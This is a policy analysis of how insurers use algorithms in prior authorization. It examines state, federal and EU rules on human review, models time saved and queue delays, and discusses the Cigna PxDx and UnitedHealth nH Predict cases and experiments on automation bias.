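Audits could reveal more, since California, Maryland, Nebraska, Texas and Washington let regulators inspect insurers' tools. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, already requires systems that hold electronic patient records to track activity, so there may well be a record of when a reviewer opened and closed a file. But the state laws mostly give regulators access to the software, and an inspector would have to think to ask for the reviewers' logs too.

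A Pennsylvania proposal would have done more to close this gap. According to Mondaq, House Bill 1925 and a nearly identical Senate bill would require a clinician to review the patient's records, document the assessment and exercise judgment independent of the AI's recommendation before refusing. A doctor who hadn't read the records would have to leave the assessment blank or make one up. The National Law Review reports that legislators tabled the House bill in May 2026. It had not passed by July. Pennsylvania's two-year session ended on November 30, 2026, so unless the bill passed in the autumn, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

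A New Hampshire bill that would have required insurers to record whether AI assisted a review died in 2026. So did a Louisiana bill that would have required the physician signing a refusal to be one "who personally reviewed the medical record", which would have made the signature of a doctor who spent five seconds on a case a false statement.

Oklahoma's bill was still pending in July, after the state's regular session had ended in May, so it has little chance of passing in its current form. It is also weaker than the others because, although a qualified professional must review each determination, the bill does not, according to Mondaq, require independent judgment or stop the reviewer from relying on the AI's output.

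### Medicare Advantage and Medicaid

Federal rules govern Medicare Advantage plans and override most state regulation of them, except on licensing and solvency. Before a plan denies a request as not medically necessary, a physician or other appropriate health professional with expertise in the relevant field of medicine must review the request. According to KFF, regulations from 2023 and guidance from 2024 add that a plan may not decide medical necessity with software that ignores the patient's individual circumstances.

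The plan may still use an algorithm to assist the decision. In the guidance's example, software predicts how long a patient will need care after leaving the hospital. The plan can consult the prediction but can't end coverage on that basis alone, and has to look at the patient's current condition. In the naviHealth case, coverage stopped almost exactly when the algorithm had predicted the need for care would end, which raises the question of whether the decision was based on the prediction alone.

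A doctor who reviews a denial in five seconds satisfies the rule on who must review it, but probably not the rule on individual circumstances, unless the software had already taken them into account. If the software has read the whole file, a plan can argue that the decision as a whole considered the patient, even though the doctor did not. California's wording is better on this point because it requires the clinician to consider the patient's history.

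Federal rules for private Medicaid plans require "an individual" with appropriate expertise to make any decision to deny a service, but don't address AI. States can add conditions, such as disclosure of AI use, through their contracts with the plans. Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, has a separate rule on clinician review for its WISeR trial of AI-assisted prior authorization.

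### Employer plans and ERISA

Most workers with insurance through an employer are in self-insured plans, in which the employer pays the medical bills itself and usually hires an insurance company to process claims. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) exempts private employers' self-insured plans from most state insurance law, and KFF expects it to also override state rules on the use of AI in claims review. Two patients in Phoenix could therefore have the same insurance card and have their claims reviewed with the same software by the same doctor, who spends five seconds on each, but only the patient whose employer bought insurance could rely on Arizona's law.

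ERISA requires a "full and fair" review of claims, but the Department of Labor has not explained what that means when a plan uses AI. The department's claims regulation requires a plan to consult a health professional when a patient appeals a refusal that involved medical judgment, but not when the plan first refuses the claim.

People who run an employer plan must also act prudently and solely in the interest of its members. The law firm McDermott warns in *Considerations for AI in employer-sponsored group health plans* that leaving critical denials to opaque AI models risks breaching this duty, and advises plans to leave the final decision to a human. The warning is reasonable, but members have so far had no success in suing employers over breaches of this duty in health plans. The Department of Labor, however, reached a settlement with a large claims administrator that it had accused of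 denying claims automatically and in bulk, without individually assessing medical necessity. The settlement set up a fund for the patients affected. That case involved no human review, so it doesn't establish whether a very short review is enough.

Patients who sue under ERISA and win can generally recover the benefit the plan refused, and sometimes legal fees, but not compensation for harm caused by the delay. An insurer or employer that wrongly refuses a $60,000 operation therefore risks little more than having to pay the $60,000 later. State insurance laws are valuable partly because they add fines and license suspensions to that risk, but ERISA keeps those laws from protecting the patients with the weakest remedies.

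Monahan (2026), in *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials*, praises fellow law professor Jennifer Oliva's proposal for getting around this. States would regulate the software as a product. A vendor would have to prove to a state office that its algorithm works before selling it, much as makers of high-risk medical devices do, and the office would keep monitoring it. ERISA might not block such regulation because the duty would fall on the vendor, not the health plan.

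Oliva concedes that courts could still decide otherwise, since the limits of ERISA's override are notoriously unclear. The proposal also wouldn't change what the reviewer has to do. Better software would make a careless signature less dangerous, but the doctor could still sign after five seconds.

### The federal attempt to override state AI laws

President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and proposed restricting some federal funds for states whose AI laws the administration considers excessive. The order does not cancel any state law. Carmel Shachar, a health policy scholar at Harvard Law School, told KFF Health News that the order may be unconstitutional, because the power to override state law generally belongs to Congress. By then, Congress had twice declined to bar states from regulating AI.

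The administration has since sent Congress recommendations called the National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence. The framework proposes national standards that would override "cumbersome" state AI laws but leave general fraud and consumer protection laws in place. As of May 2026 these were still only recommendations, and KFF considered it unclear whether rules on AI in health insurance would survive.

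A federal ban on state AI laws would threaten Texas's rule on automated systems and Iowa's sole-basis clause. It would be much harder to apply to Arizona's law, which requires a doctor to think independently and doesn't mention AI. States worried about a federal override could copy Arizona's wording and lose little beyond the audits and disclosures that apply specifically to software.

### The European approach

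European law addresses the same problem through data protection. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone an operation would normally count as such an effect.

European data protection authorities interpret "solely" strictly, which makes it a stronger safeguard than Iowa's similarly worded "sole basis". Under their 2018 guidance, token human involvement is not enough. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. On this interpretation, a refusal that a reviewer signs after five seconds is still a solely automated decision.

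In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that calculating a person's credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. The same reasoning could also apply to an insurer whose reviewers nearly always follow the software.

Under Article 22's exceptions, a company may automate a decision if a contract makes this necessary, the person explicitly consents, or a law allows it, with stricter conditions for health data. If the company relies on contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result, which is closer to review on appeal than to referral for review. Germany's data protection act lets insurers automate a decision that grants the customer's request in full. They may automate a refusal only if they are applying binding rules on payment for treatment, and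 the customer can then ask for human intervention.

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare services, AI that triages emergency patients, and many AI-based medical devices. AI that a private insurer uses to refuse a particular treatment is not clearly on the list, which mentions health insurance only for pricing and risk assessment.

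Developers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, override them and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Organizations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026 for listed uses such as eligibility decisions, and a year later for AI in products such as medical devices. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to move the start to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in products.

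Users of high-risk systems will also have to keep the systems' logs for at least six months. Those logs would reveal a five-second review if they showed when the doctor received the software's output and when the refusal followed, but the Act doesn't specifically require systems to record how long a reviewer spent on each file.

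## How much of the time saved by automation review takes back

Insurers automate prior authorization largely to save staff time. A law that requires doctors to read the records before refusing a request, instead of signing after five seconds, takes back some of that time. How much depends on the share of requests the software refers to doctors and on how long each review takes.

### Automating 80% of requests can save only half the time

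The requests that software can approve are mostly easy ones, which staff used to handle quickly, so approving 80% of requests saves less than 80% of staff time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an insurer receives 10,000 requests and its software approves the 8,000 easy ones. If an easy request took staff 5 minutes and a hard one 20, they spent 40,000 minutes on the easy requests and another 40,000 on the 2,000 hard ones. If reviewers still spend 20 minutes on each hard request, the insurer saves only 50% of staff time.

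In general, let *r* be the referral rate, the share of all requests that the software passes to a human. Let *e* and *h* be the minutes a person spent on an easy and a hard request before automation, and let *v* be the minutes a reviewer spends on each referred request. Before automation, the average request took (1 − *r*)*e* + *rh* minutes of staff time. With automation it takes *rv*, because approved requests take none. The share of staff time saved is therefore:

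1 − *rv* / ((1 − *r*)*e* + *rh*)

The formula does not include the cost of the software. In the example, the average request took 8 minutes before automation and takes 4 minutes after it. The table shows how the saving changes with the length of a review.

| Review time per referred request | Total review time | Staff time saved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 seconds | 3 hours | 99.8% |
| 4 minutes | 133 hours | 90% |
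| 10 minutes | 333 hours | 75% |
| 20 minutes | 667 hours | 50% |
| 30 minutes | 1,000 hours | 25% |
| 40 minutes | 1,333 hours | 0% |

Gail Miller's supervisor at EviCore required a pace of four minutes per review. The system looks more efficient when reviewers read less, so a large time saving is not evidence that patients are getting a proper review.

The referral rate matters just as much. Anterior's software would have left 56% of requests to a person, and with the same invented minutes the saving would be only 16%. Rates also differ widely within one company. According to the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), CVS documents from 2022 indicate that the company automatically approved 76% of Medicare Advantage requests for surgeries and other procedures, but 11% of those concerning length of stay or admission to hospitals and other facilities.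 With the invented minutes, automation would save 44% of staff time on the procedures and 3% on the facility decisions. In cancer screening, where nearly every result is negative, automation with referral would save almost nothing unless the reviews got shorter.

Automation also changes the mix of cases reviewers see. In the example, they spent an average of 8 minutes on a request before automation, so a manager could reasonably expect seven or eight an hour. Afterwards they see only the 20-minute cases. A manager who keeps the old target gives them less than half the time they need, even without deciding to make reviews less thorough.

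### Whether software shortens each review

In internal tests, UnitedHealthcare's tool that points clinicians to evidence cut six to ten minutes from each review. Cutting that much from a 20-minute review would raise the saving in the example from 50% to between 65% and 75%. The Senate report does not say how long reviews took before the tool, so the proportion of time saved at UnitedHealthcare is unknown.

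Accurate software does not always shorten review. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), three doctors reviewed 24 AI-drafted reports on how well patients were keeping to their treatment. The doctors changed only about 8% of the text and found no serious safety problem. But they rated the time and effort saved at an average of 4.8 on a ten-point scale, where 5 meant no different from writing the report themselves. One of the three rated it clearly worse than writing the report.

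Zhang and colleagues attribute this to accountability, since a doctor who is responsible for a report has to check all of it, however good the draft. The pilot was very small, relied on the doctors' impressions instead of measured times, and did not involve insurance. Still, the explanation probably applies to refusals too. A reviewer who takes the duty seriously has to read the same pages as before to find what the software missed. If the reviewer must also check the software's reasoning and write down specific grounds for refusal, *v* could exceed *h*.

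Mello and colleagues consider thorough review before a denial necessary "even if less time is saved". They want insurers to attest that a medical professional assesses complex requests without an AI-written summary of the file or an AI recommendation to deny. Their proposal would keep *v* close to *h*, but the insurer would still save the time its staff spent on easy approvals.

### What a review costs

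Published figures for the cost of a prior authorization request vary widely. An advocacy sheet, the North Carolina Medical Society's *Prior Authorization* (2025), gives about $3 for the insurer and $11 for the clinician. It attributes these figures to CAQH, an organization that surveys health plans and medical practices about administrative costs. If a nurse costs an insurer $60 an hour, $3 pays for three minutes of the nurse's time. The estimate is presumably an average that includes many simple requests, so it is a poor guide to the cost of reviewing a difficult one.

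CVS's estimate for a more demanding type of request is much higher. In October 2022 the company calculated that automatically approving up to 174,000 initial reviews of inpatient admissions would save at most $13.3 million in administrative costs, or about $76 each. The figure reflects the pay and time of the staff who review requests.

Much of the work falls on the doctor's office, where some of the largest savings don't require automating the insurer's decision. CAQH (2026) reports that a medical practice saves 15 minutes per authorization by using the standard electronic format instead of fax, email or mail. According to the 2025 edition of CAQH's annual index, health plans handled only 40% of prior authorizations fully electronically, up from 35% a year earlier. MACPAC cites a case study in which drafting a request letter for orthopedic surgery took ten minutes with generative AI, instead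 of one to two hours. This is a single case, but the time saved is longer than the insurer's entire review in the example.

Requiring human review may add little to public spending. MACPAC recommends that federal rules make clear that a person with appropriate expertise must make every Medicaid denial based on medical necessity. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that this would not affect direct federal Medicaid spending. Most plans already pay people to review denials, so the rule would mainly require them to continue. MACPAC expects few changes at private Medicaid plans, but some states may have to add reviews to the programs they run themselves.

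### The time it takes to correct one wrong refusal

The saving in staff time shows what review costs but not what patients get for it. Let *w* be the share of referred negatives that are wrong, and *s* the share of those wrong negatives that the reviewer catches. Each review then has a probability of *ws* of correcting a wrong negative, so on average it takes 1/(*ws*) reviews to correct one. At *v* minutes per review, the time per correction is:

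*v* / (*w* × *s*)

If 10% of the 2,000 referred requests in the earlier example are wrong negatives and reviewers catch 60% of those, they correct 120 and miss 80. Reviewing all 2,000 requests at 20 minutes each takes 40,000 minutes, which works out to about five and a half hours per correction.

Each correction takes much more review time when wrong negatives are rare. If 1% of referred negatives are wrong, each correction takes about 56 hours. If 0.1% are wrong, it takes about 556 hours, or 14 weeks of full-time work. Improving the software therefore increases the time per correction, because reviewers have to read more correct negatives to find a wrong one.

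Real values of *w* are hard to find. Anterior's nurses would have approved 203 of the 4,035 requests that the software escalated. If they were right, at least 5% of the software's referrals should have been approvals, and doctors may have approved more at the next stage. The AMA's *Now is time to reform prior authorization in Medicare Advantage* cites the federal inspector general's 2022 finding that traditional Medicare would have covered 13% of the requests that Medicare Advantage plans denied. If *w* were 13%, a correction in the example would take a little over four hours. But the 13% is a share of final denials, so it includes mistakes that human reviewers made or missed and doesn't measure the software's errors.

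The catch rate *s* is even harder to measure, because someone has to review the cases again, more carefully, to find what the first reviewer missed. It probably also depends on *v*. Suppose an insurer halves the review time to 10 minutes and the catch rate falls from 60% to 30%. Each correction still takes 333 minutes of review, but reviewers now correct 60 wrong refusals instead of 120.

A five-second review can look even better when measured by time per correction. If it catches 1% of the 200 wrong refusals, it corrects two and takes about 83 minutes per correction, a quarter of the time a careful review needs. The other 198 patients go without their treatment. An insurer or regulator that tracks time per correction should therefore also track how many wrong refusals remain.

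### Choosing which refusals to review

If each correction takes 56 hours, those hours might do more good elsewhere. Selective referral sends a negative decision to a human only if the expected harm prevented exceeds the cost of the review. Let *p* be the probability that the decision is wrong, *H* the harm it would do if uncorrected, and *c* the cost of a review. The rule is to review when *p* × *s* × *H* > *c*, or equivalently when *p* > *c*/(*sH*).

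Suppose a 20-minute review costs $30 and catches 60% of wrong refusals. If wrongly refusing a heart scan does $5,000 worth of harm, a human should review the refusal whenever it has more than a 1% chance of being wrong. If wrongly refusing a knee brace does $200 worth of harm, the threshold is 25%. These numbers are also invented, but they show that a low error rate alone can't justify skipping review, because even an unlikely mistake can do enough harm to make review worthwhile.

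The rule needs a dollar value for harm as well as reliable probabilities, and patients and insurers are unlikely to agree on that value. Where state law requires the review, insurers could still use the rule to decide how much time each refusal gets, with a second reviewer for the heart scan and a shorter check for the knee brace.

Review could also be selective within a single case. Most research on when AI should hand decisions to people, known as learning to defer, concerns whether to hand over a whole case. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, instead study which parts of a case a person should judge. In their simplest model, the value of asking a human about one factor depends on how much the human's judgment varies in ways that the AI's assessment can't predict, and how much that variation affects the outcome. If the AI is always too generous on a factor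 by the same amount, a simple adjustment fixes the error, so that factor isn't worth a human's time.

Tan and colleagues tested this on up to 3,408 papers submitted to a machine learning conference, using ten aspects of each paper, such as originality and rigor. The AI's assessments combined with human judgments on three aspects predicted reviewers' average scores almost as well as human judgments on all ten. Another AI had extracted the human judgments from the reviews that contained the scores, which favored the method, but the result held when the judgments and scores came from different reviewers.

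In prior authorization, this would mean asking the reviewer only about the two or three decisive clinical criteria that the software can't settle. That could cut review time a great deal, but a reviewer who checks only the criteria the software flags won't notice errors it makes with high confidence. In California, where a clinician has to consider the patient's history and circumstances, such a limited review probably wouldn't be enough for a refusal.

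Insurers already use selective review, but they weigh their own costs rather than the harm to patients. When CVS tested its model for approving admissions, the setting meant to maximize savings approved a request automatically only if the labor cost saved exceeded the expected medical cost of approving something staff would have denied. In 2022 the company estimated that 225,000 denials of inpatient admissions had saved it $2.5 billion, or about $11,000 each, while an automatic approval saved about $76. With those figures, the rule would send any request with more than a 0.7% chance of denial to a human.

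This helps explain why CVS planned to automate so few approvals of post-acute care. In its 2019 tests, the model wrongly approved, by the company's standard, 0.5% of hospital admissions but 5.2% of post-acute admissions. A presentation the following month suggested automatically approving 12.2% of Medicare Advantage admissions overall, but only 2.0% of post-acute admissions.

The same figures weaken the argument that insurers can't afford careful review. By CVS's estimates, reviewing an admission pays for itself if one review in 145 leads to a denial. An insurer that can pay people to look for reasons to deny an $11,000 stay can also pay them to check that the denial is right. The argument is stronger for cheap services, where a review may cost as much as the treatment.

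Another way to choose cases for review is to predict which denials patients will appeal. In December 2022 and January 2023, UnitedHealthcare staff discussed using machine learning to flag requests that resembled ones patients had appealed. One stated goal was to make the correct decision early and avoid an appeal. The Senate subcommittee suspected that the effort was aimed at denials likely to be appealed rather than at wrongful denials in general. If so, patients too ill or discouraged to appeal would benefit least.

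### Why a few more referrals can cause long delays

A referred request takes longer than its 20 minutes of review because it first has to wait for a free reviewer. In a simple queue model, the average time from arrival to decision is 1/(capacity − arrivals), with both measured in requests per day. The model assumes that requests arrive at random, review times vary, and a single reviewer takes cases in order. A reviewer who averages 20 minutes per case can handle 24 in an eight-hour day.

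| Requests arriving per day | Reviewer's workload | Average time to a decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 50% | 40 minutes |
| 20 | 83% | 2 hours |
| 22 | 92% | 4 hours |
| 23 | 96% | 1 working day |
| 23.5 | 98% | 2 working days |
| 23.9 | 99.6% | 10 working days |

The wait grows so quickly because a reviewer can't save an idle hour on Monday for a rush on Tuesday. The less slack the reviewer has, the longer it takes to clear the backlog from a busy morning, and with almost no slack, the backlog is still there when the next rush arrives.

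A small increase in the share of requests the software refers can therefore make waits much longer. If this insurer receives 100 requests a day and refers 22% of them, the average referred patient waits half a working day. At 23% the wait doubles, and at 24% the backlog keeps growing. An insurer that adjusts its software to refer slightly more requests, as former employees said EviCore could, may delay everyone in the queue. Real insurers have many reviewers who share the work and can pay for overtime, so serious delays start at a higher workload than in the table, but they rise in the same way.

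This is more pressing because the federal rule that requires plans to give specific reasons for refusals also cuts the time that private Medicaid plans have for a standard decision from 14 days to 7. In the model, at 23.5 requests a day, requests take two working days on average, but about 8% take more than five working days and would miss a seven-day limit. One plan told MACPAC that it might struggle to meet the time limits without further automation.

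Automation can shorten the wait for patients whose requests are referred to a reviewer, as well as for those approved automatically, because it takes the easy requests out of the reviewers' queue, but only if the insurer keeps enough reviewers. MACPAC reports a vendor's figure of 29 seconds for the median approval in some automated systems. If the insurer then cuts its review team until each reviewer is as busy as before, referred patients still wait at least as long. CVS's 2019 plan was to review 16% more requests with 9% fewer staff, which would have increased each person's workload by about 28% without automation.

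### Whether cheaper review leads to more of it

An insurer saves money by requiring authorization for a service if the denials save more than the reviews cost. If each review costs $76, as CVS estimated for admissions, and each denial saves a hypothetical $1,000, the insurer must deny more than 7.6% of requests to come out ahead. If software cuts the average cost per request to $20, that threshold falls to 2%. The insurer then has a reason to require authorization for more services, including those for which doctors' requests are nearly always justified. Its calculation leaves out the doctor's paperwork and the patient's wait.

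This is the mechanism behind the fear Mello and colleagues describe, that cheaper reviews will worsen a flawed process. CVS's records give that fear some support. Between 2019 and 2022, the number of post-acute requests CVS subjected to prior authorization rose 57.5%, while enrollment grew roughly 40%. A March 2022 agenda for a meeting on automation included a "significant opportunity" to approve more requests automatically. The company had meanwhile put aside a plan to require fewer authorizations because the lost savings would be "too large to move forward".

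But CVS's total requests grew at almost the same rate as enrollment over the same period. If cheaper review had led the company to require authorization for everything, the total should have grown faster. The increase was in post-acute care, where denials saved the most money and the company automated the fewest decisions, so the profit from denials explains it better than the falling cost of review does.

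Insurers reply that automation makes a necessary check less burdensome. In AJMC's *Transforming Prior Authorization to Facilitate Quality Care*, a health insurance executive argues that combining new technology with clinical review makes the process more efficient while keeping the value of a clinician's assessment. CVS told the Senate subcommittee that it kept trying to approve more requests automatically. Insurers have also pledged to streamline prior authorization. If software approves most requests within seconds, requiring authorization for more services may add little burden for patients.

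The consulting firm Milliman warns in *Benchmarking commercial prior authorization program design* that abolishing prior authorization would probably raise premiums and patients' out-of-pocket costs, and it favors reform instead. Its comparison of 23 commercial insurers also shows how much room there is for reform, since the insurers in one half of its ranking required review for 43% fewer billing codes than the average insurer in the other half. Comparing the list of codes that each insurer required review for before and after it automated would show whether cheaper review had made the list longer.

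## Whether reviewers correct the machine's wrong refusals

Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had persistent bone pain. In the fall of 2021, a blood test confirmed his doctor's suspicion that he lacked vitamin D. Cigna, which managed his employer's health plan, refused to pay the $350 bill, calling the test "not medically necessary" in a letter signed by one of its medical directors. Van Terheyden appealed, but a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, even though the test had been ordered to find out whether he had one. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read his medical record and judged the test necessary, and Cigna eventually paid.

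Two doctors had put their names to this refusal before a third reversed it.

### Refusals signed in batches at Cigna

ProPublica reported the case in March 2023, using Cigna's internal records and interviews with former employees. Van Terheyden's claim had gone through a system called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. Cigna keeps a list of the tests and treatments it accepts for particular illnesses, and the software flags claims that don't match. The list is fixed, so PxDx is much simpler than most of what people now call AI. According to the former employees, company doctors then sign the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign 50.

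According to the company's records, its doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours of work. At 20 minutes per claim, the work would have taken 100,000 hours, enough to occupy about 300 doctors full time for those two months. One medical director refused 121,000 claims.

PxDx also changed which claims were worth refusing. An ordinary refusal on medical grounds passes through a nurse and a doctor, which former executives said can cost a few hundred dollars. Alan Muney, the former pediatrician whose team built PxDx, said it had been cheaper to pay small claims. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test that it had been paying for without review to the PxDx list, and it went on to do so. Officials expected to refuse more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. An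 ordinary review could cost more than that, so the plan made financial sense only if a doctor spent almost no time on each refusal.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system exists to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say PxDx lets doctors reject claims without examining them. But Muney told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviews PxDx refusals. Cigna also pointed out, correctly, that these reviews happen after treatment and so never deny anyone care, although the patient may still have to pay the bill.

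Two members of Cigna plans, Suzanne Kisting-Leung and Ayesha Smiley, have sued the company in federal court in California. The Hospitalist reports that they accuse Cigna of failing to give claims the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that state rules require. Cigna was still fighting the case in late September 2026, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the insurance industry. The figures for the number and speed of the refusals come from Cigna's own records, but Cigna disputes the account of what its doctors did. No court has decided whether the practice was illegal.

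No one outside Cigna knows how many of the 300,000 refusals were wrong. Muney argued that the list identifies claims the company has a right to refuse, and if the list were perfect, a careful reviewer would have nothing to correct. But a doctor spending 1.2 seconds on a claim could hardly have noticed a mistake. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would contest a PxDx refusal, so appeals would not have caught many mistakes either.

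### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

The naviHealth algorithm that projected 16.6 days of care for one nursing facility patient is called nH Predict. It predicts how many days of care a patient will need after leaving the hospital by comparing the patient with a database of about six million others.

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in the spring of 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family then paid for nearly a year of care, until he died. His estate is the lead plaintiff in a suit filed in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. Payerchin's *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients’ health insurance coverage, lawsuit says* covered the suit at the time. The class could include thousands of people in 21 states.

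The widely repeated claim that the algorithm has a "90% error rate" comes from this suit. According to the complaint, patients who appealed won about 90% of the time, but only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If both figures are right, about 0.18% of denials are known to have been reversed. Nobody reviewed the rest, so the true error rate could be anywhere from about 0.18% to nearly 100%. The 0.2% appeal rate also looks low for this kind of care. PALTmed (2026), an association for clinicians in post-acute and long-term care, summarizes a federal report in which patients and doctors appealed 18% of refused admissions to skilled nursing facilities. Lokken's case was different, though, because the insurer ended a stay that had already begun.

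Company documents provide better evidence that the algorithm influenced decisions. The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found a January 2022 presentation in which a naviHealth coordinator runs nH Predict while the patient is still in the hospital, "to determine optimal" placement afterward. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for skilled nursing facilities was nine times as high in 2022 as in 2019, and the subcommittee found that denials accelerated once naviHealth began managing this care. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that naviHealth's 2023 target was to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the projected length, and that employees who missed it risked discipline.

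One percent of a projected 20-day stay is less than five hours. If the target applied to each patient, reviewers had almost no freedom to depart from the algorithm's projection. If it applied to an average over many patients, a reviewer could offset a longer stay with a shorter one, but could not correct an algorithm that projected stays that were too short for nearly everyone.

UnitedHealth responded to the suit by saying that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions. It described the tool as a guide for informing families and caregivers about the help a patient may need, and said that the company's coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria. According to a 2026 letter in *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*, from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, UnitedHealthcare, CVS and Humana all told the Senate subcommittee that only human reviewers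 could issue final denials. The senators think that employees may still have been under pressure to follow the software.

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim allowed the plaintiffs to proceed with their claims that UnitedHealth breached its contracts by breaking its promises about how it would make coverage decisions. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over information on how it built nH Predict, whether it meant the tool to replace doctors, and what savings it expected. By the end of September the case was moving toward a decision on whether it could proceed as a class action. Humana, which also used naviHealth, faces a similar suit.

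*Implications of Current Litigation on the Design of AI Tools* (Mansi and Riedl, 2025) surveys 31 lawsuits and reported harms. When tools made for doctors worked badly, the doctors complained and the developers withdrew most of them, but patients had to go to court over the tools that insurers used. A doctor has to work with a bad tool every day, whereas an insurance reviewer may never find out what happened to the patient. The plaintiffs in the Lokken case have yet to prove that the insurer's tool overruled patients' doctors, although the paper treats such claims as settled.

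### Judging before or after seeing a faulty answer

A reviewer who has time to read the file may still miss a wrong refusal because of automation bias. One proposed remedy is to hide the software's answer until the reviewer has recorded a judgment. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues tested this in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), but with members of the public on a legal task, so their results are only indirect evidence about doctors and insurance files.

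In the first experiment, 150 people from Spain each read three criminal cases, each with seven witness statements that pointed to guilt or innocence. A fictitious AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low, and was right in the first two cases and wrong in the third. Participants could rate it high, medium or low. One group saw the AI's rating first, confirmed or changed it, and then gave a final judgment with the rating off the screen. The other group judged first, then saw the rating and confirmed or changed it. The table shows how many were right about the third case.

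| | Judged first (74 people) | Saw the AI's rating first (76 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right with the AI's rating off the screen | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Right with the AI's wrong rating on the screen | 43.2% | 34.2% |

People who had not yet seen the wrong rating judged much better than those who had, but they lost much of that advantage once they saw it. In the group that judged first, 49 people were right before seeing the rating and only 32 were right afterward. The remaining gap between the groups, 43.2% correct against 34.2%, was small enough to be due to chance.

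Only 10 people in the group that judged first and 15 in the other group accepted the machine's wrong rating. There were three possible answers, and 32 and 35 people respectively chose "medium". The wrong rating mostly made people unsure. An insurance reviewer often has no middle option when deciding whether to cover a heart scan, and the experiment doesn't show how these people would have chosen between yes and no.

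Agudo and colleagues repeated the test with 260 Spanish speakers from several countries, using nine cases with clearer evidence. The AI was wrong about three of them. Participants rated the probability of guilt from 0 to 100. When the statements pointed to innocence and the AI suggested guilt, people who judged before seeing the AI's rating gave an average of 18, compared with 28 for those who saw it first. When the statements pointed to guilt and the AI suggested innocence, the averages were 80 and 71. But with the wrong rating on the screen, the two groups were about equally likely to get all three of these cases right (31.3% and 29.5%).

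Hiding the AI's answer can also make reviewers less accurate when the AI is right. In the first experiment, 63.2% of those who saw the AI's answer first were right about both of the cases it had rated correctly, against 35.1% of those who judged first. The second experiment found no significant difference. The benefit of hiding the answer therefore depends partly on how often the AI is wrong. The experimental AI was wrong a third of the time, while Anterior's nurses would have approved only 5% of the requests that its software escalated.

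The experiments support hiding the software's answer at first, but only if the reviewer's initial judgment affects the decision. A reviewer who can change it unnoticed after seeing the answer will probably make about as many mistakes as if the answer had never been hidden. Agudo and colleagues suggest that the human should judge first, the AI should give a second opinion, and another person should settle any disagreement. For refusals, a simpler rule could be that the insurer approves any request the reviewer would approve before seeing the software's answer. This protects patients from a faulty recommendation, but the software can no longer catch a reviewer's wrong approval.

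Another difficulty is that reviewers know the software didn't approve the requests referred to them, even when its reasons are hidden. An insurer could mix in requests that the software would have approved, so that reviewers couldn't assume a refusal. If these made up one in five of the files reviewed, the number of reviews would rise by a quarter, but the insurer would also learn how often its reviewers disagree with the software's approvals.

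Some evidence from medicine suggests that faulty negative advice misleads people. Agudo and colleagues cite an experiment in which prescribing errors rose by 56.9% when a program wrongly warned that a drug was unsuitable for the patient.

### Radiologists who saw the AI's predictions

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 227 professional radiologists. They assessed chest X-rays from 324 past patients with no other information, with the AI's estimated probability of each disease, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. Many of these diseases have no definitive test, so the researchers used the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as the standard for a correct answer.

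The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When radiologists saw its predictions, their estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's. But the radiologists became no more accurate on average, and they took 4% longer. Access to the clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced their average error by 4%.

The average includes both gains and losses. Agarwal and colleagues found that the AI's predictions helped when the AI was confident that a disease was absent. The predictions did harm when the AI was unsure, and also when the radiologist would have been confident without AI that the disease was absent.

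To explain this, the researchers modeled how radiologists combine the two sources of information. The model uses log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that a disease is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

log-odds of the final estimate = *b* × (evidence from the AI) + *d* × (log-odds of the radiologist's own estimate)

An ideal reader would set both weights, *b* and *d*, to 1 and count only what the AI's prediction adds to what the reader already knows. On average, the radiologists gave the AI's prediction a weight of about 0.26 and their own judgment about 0.87. They gave the AI too little weight, which is the opposite of automation bias. They also treated its prediction as independent of their own, although both came from the same image.

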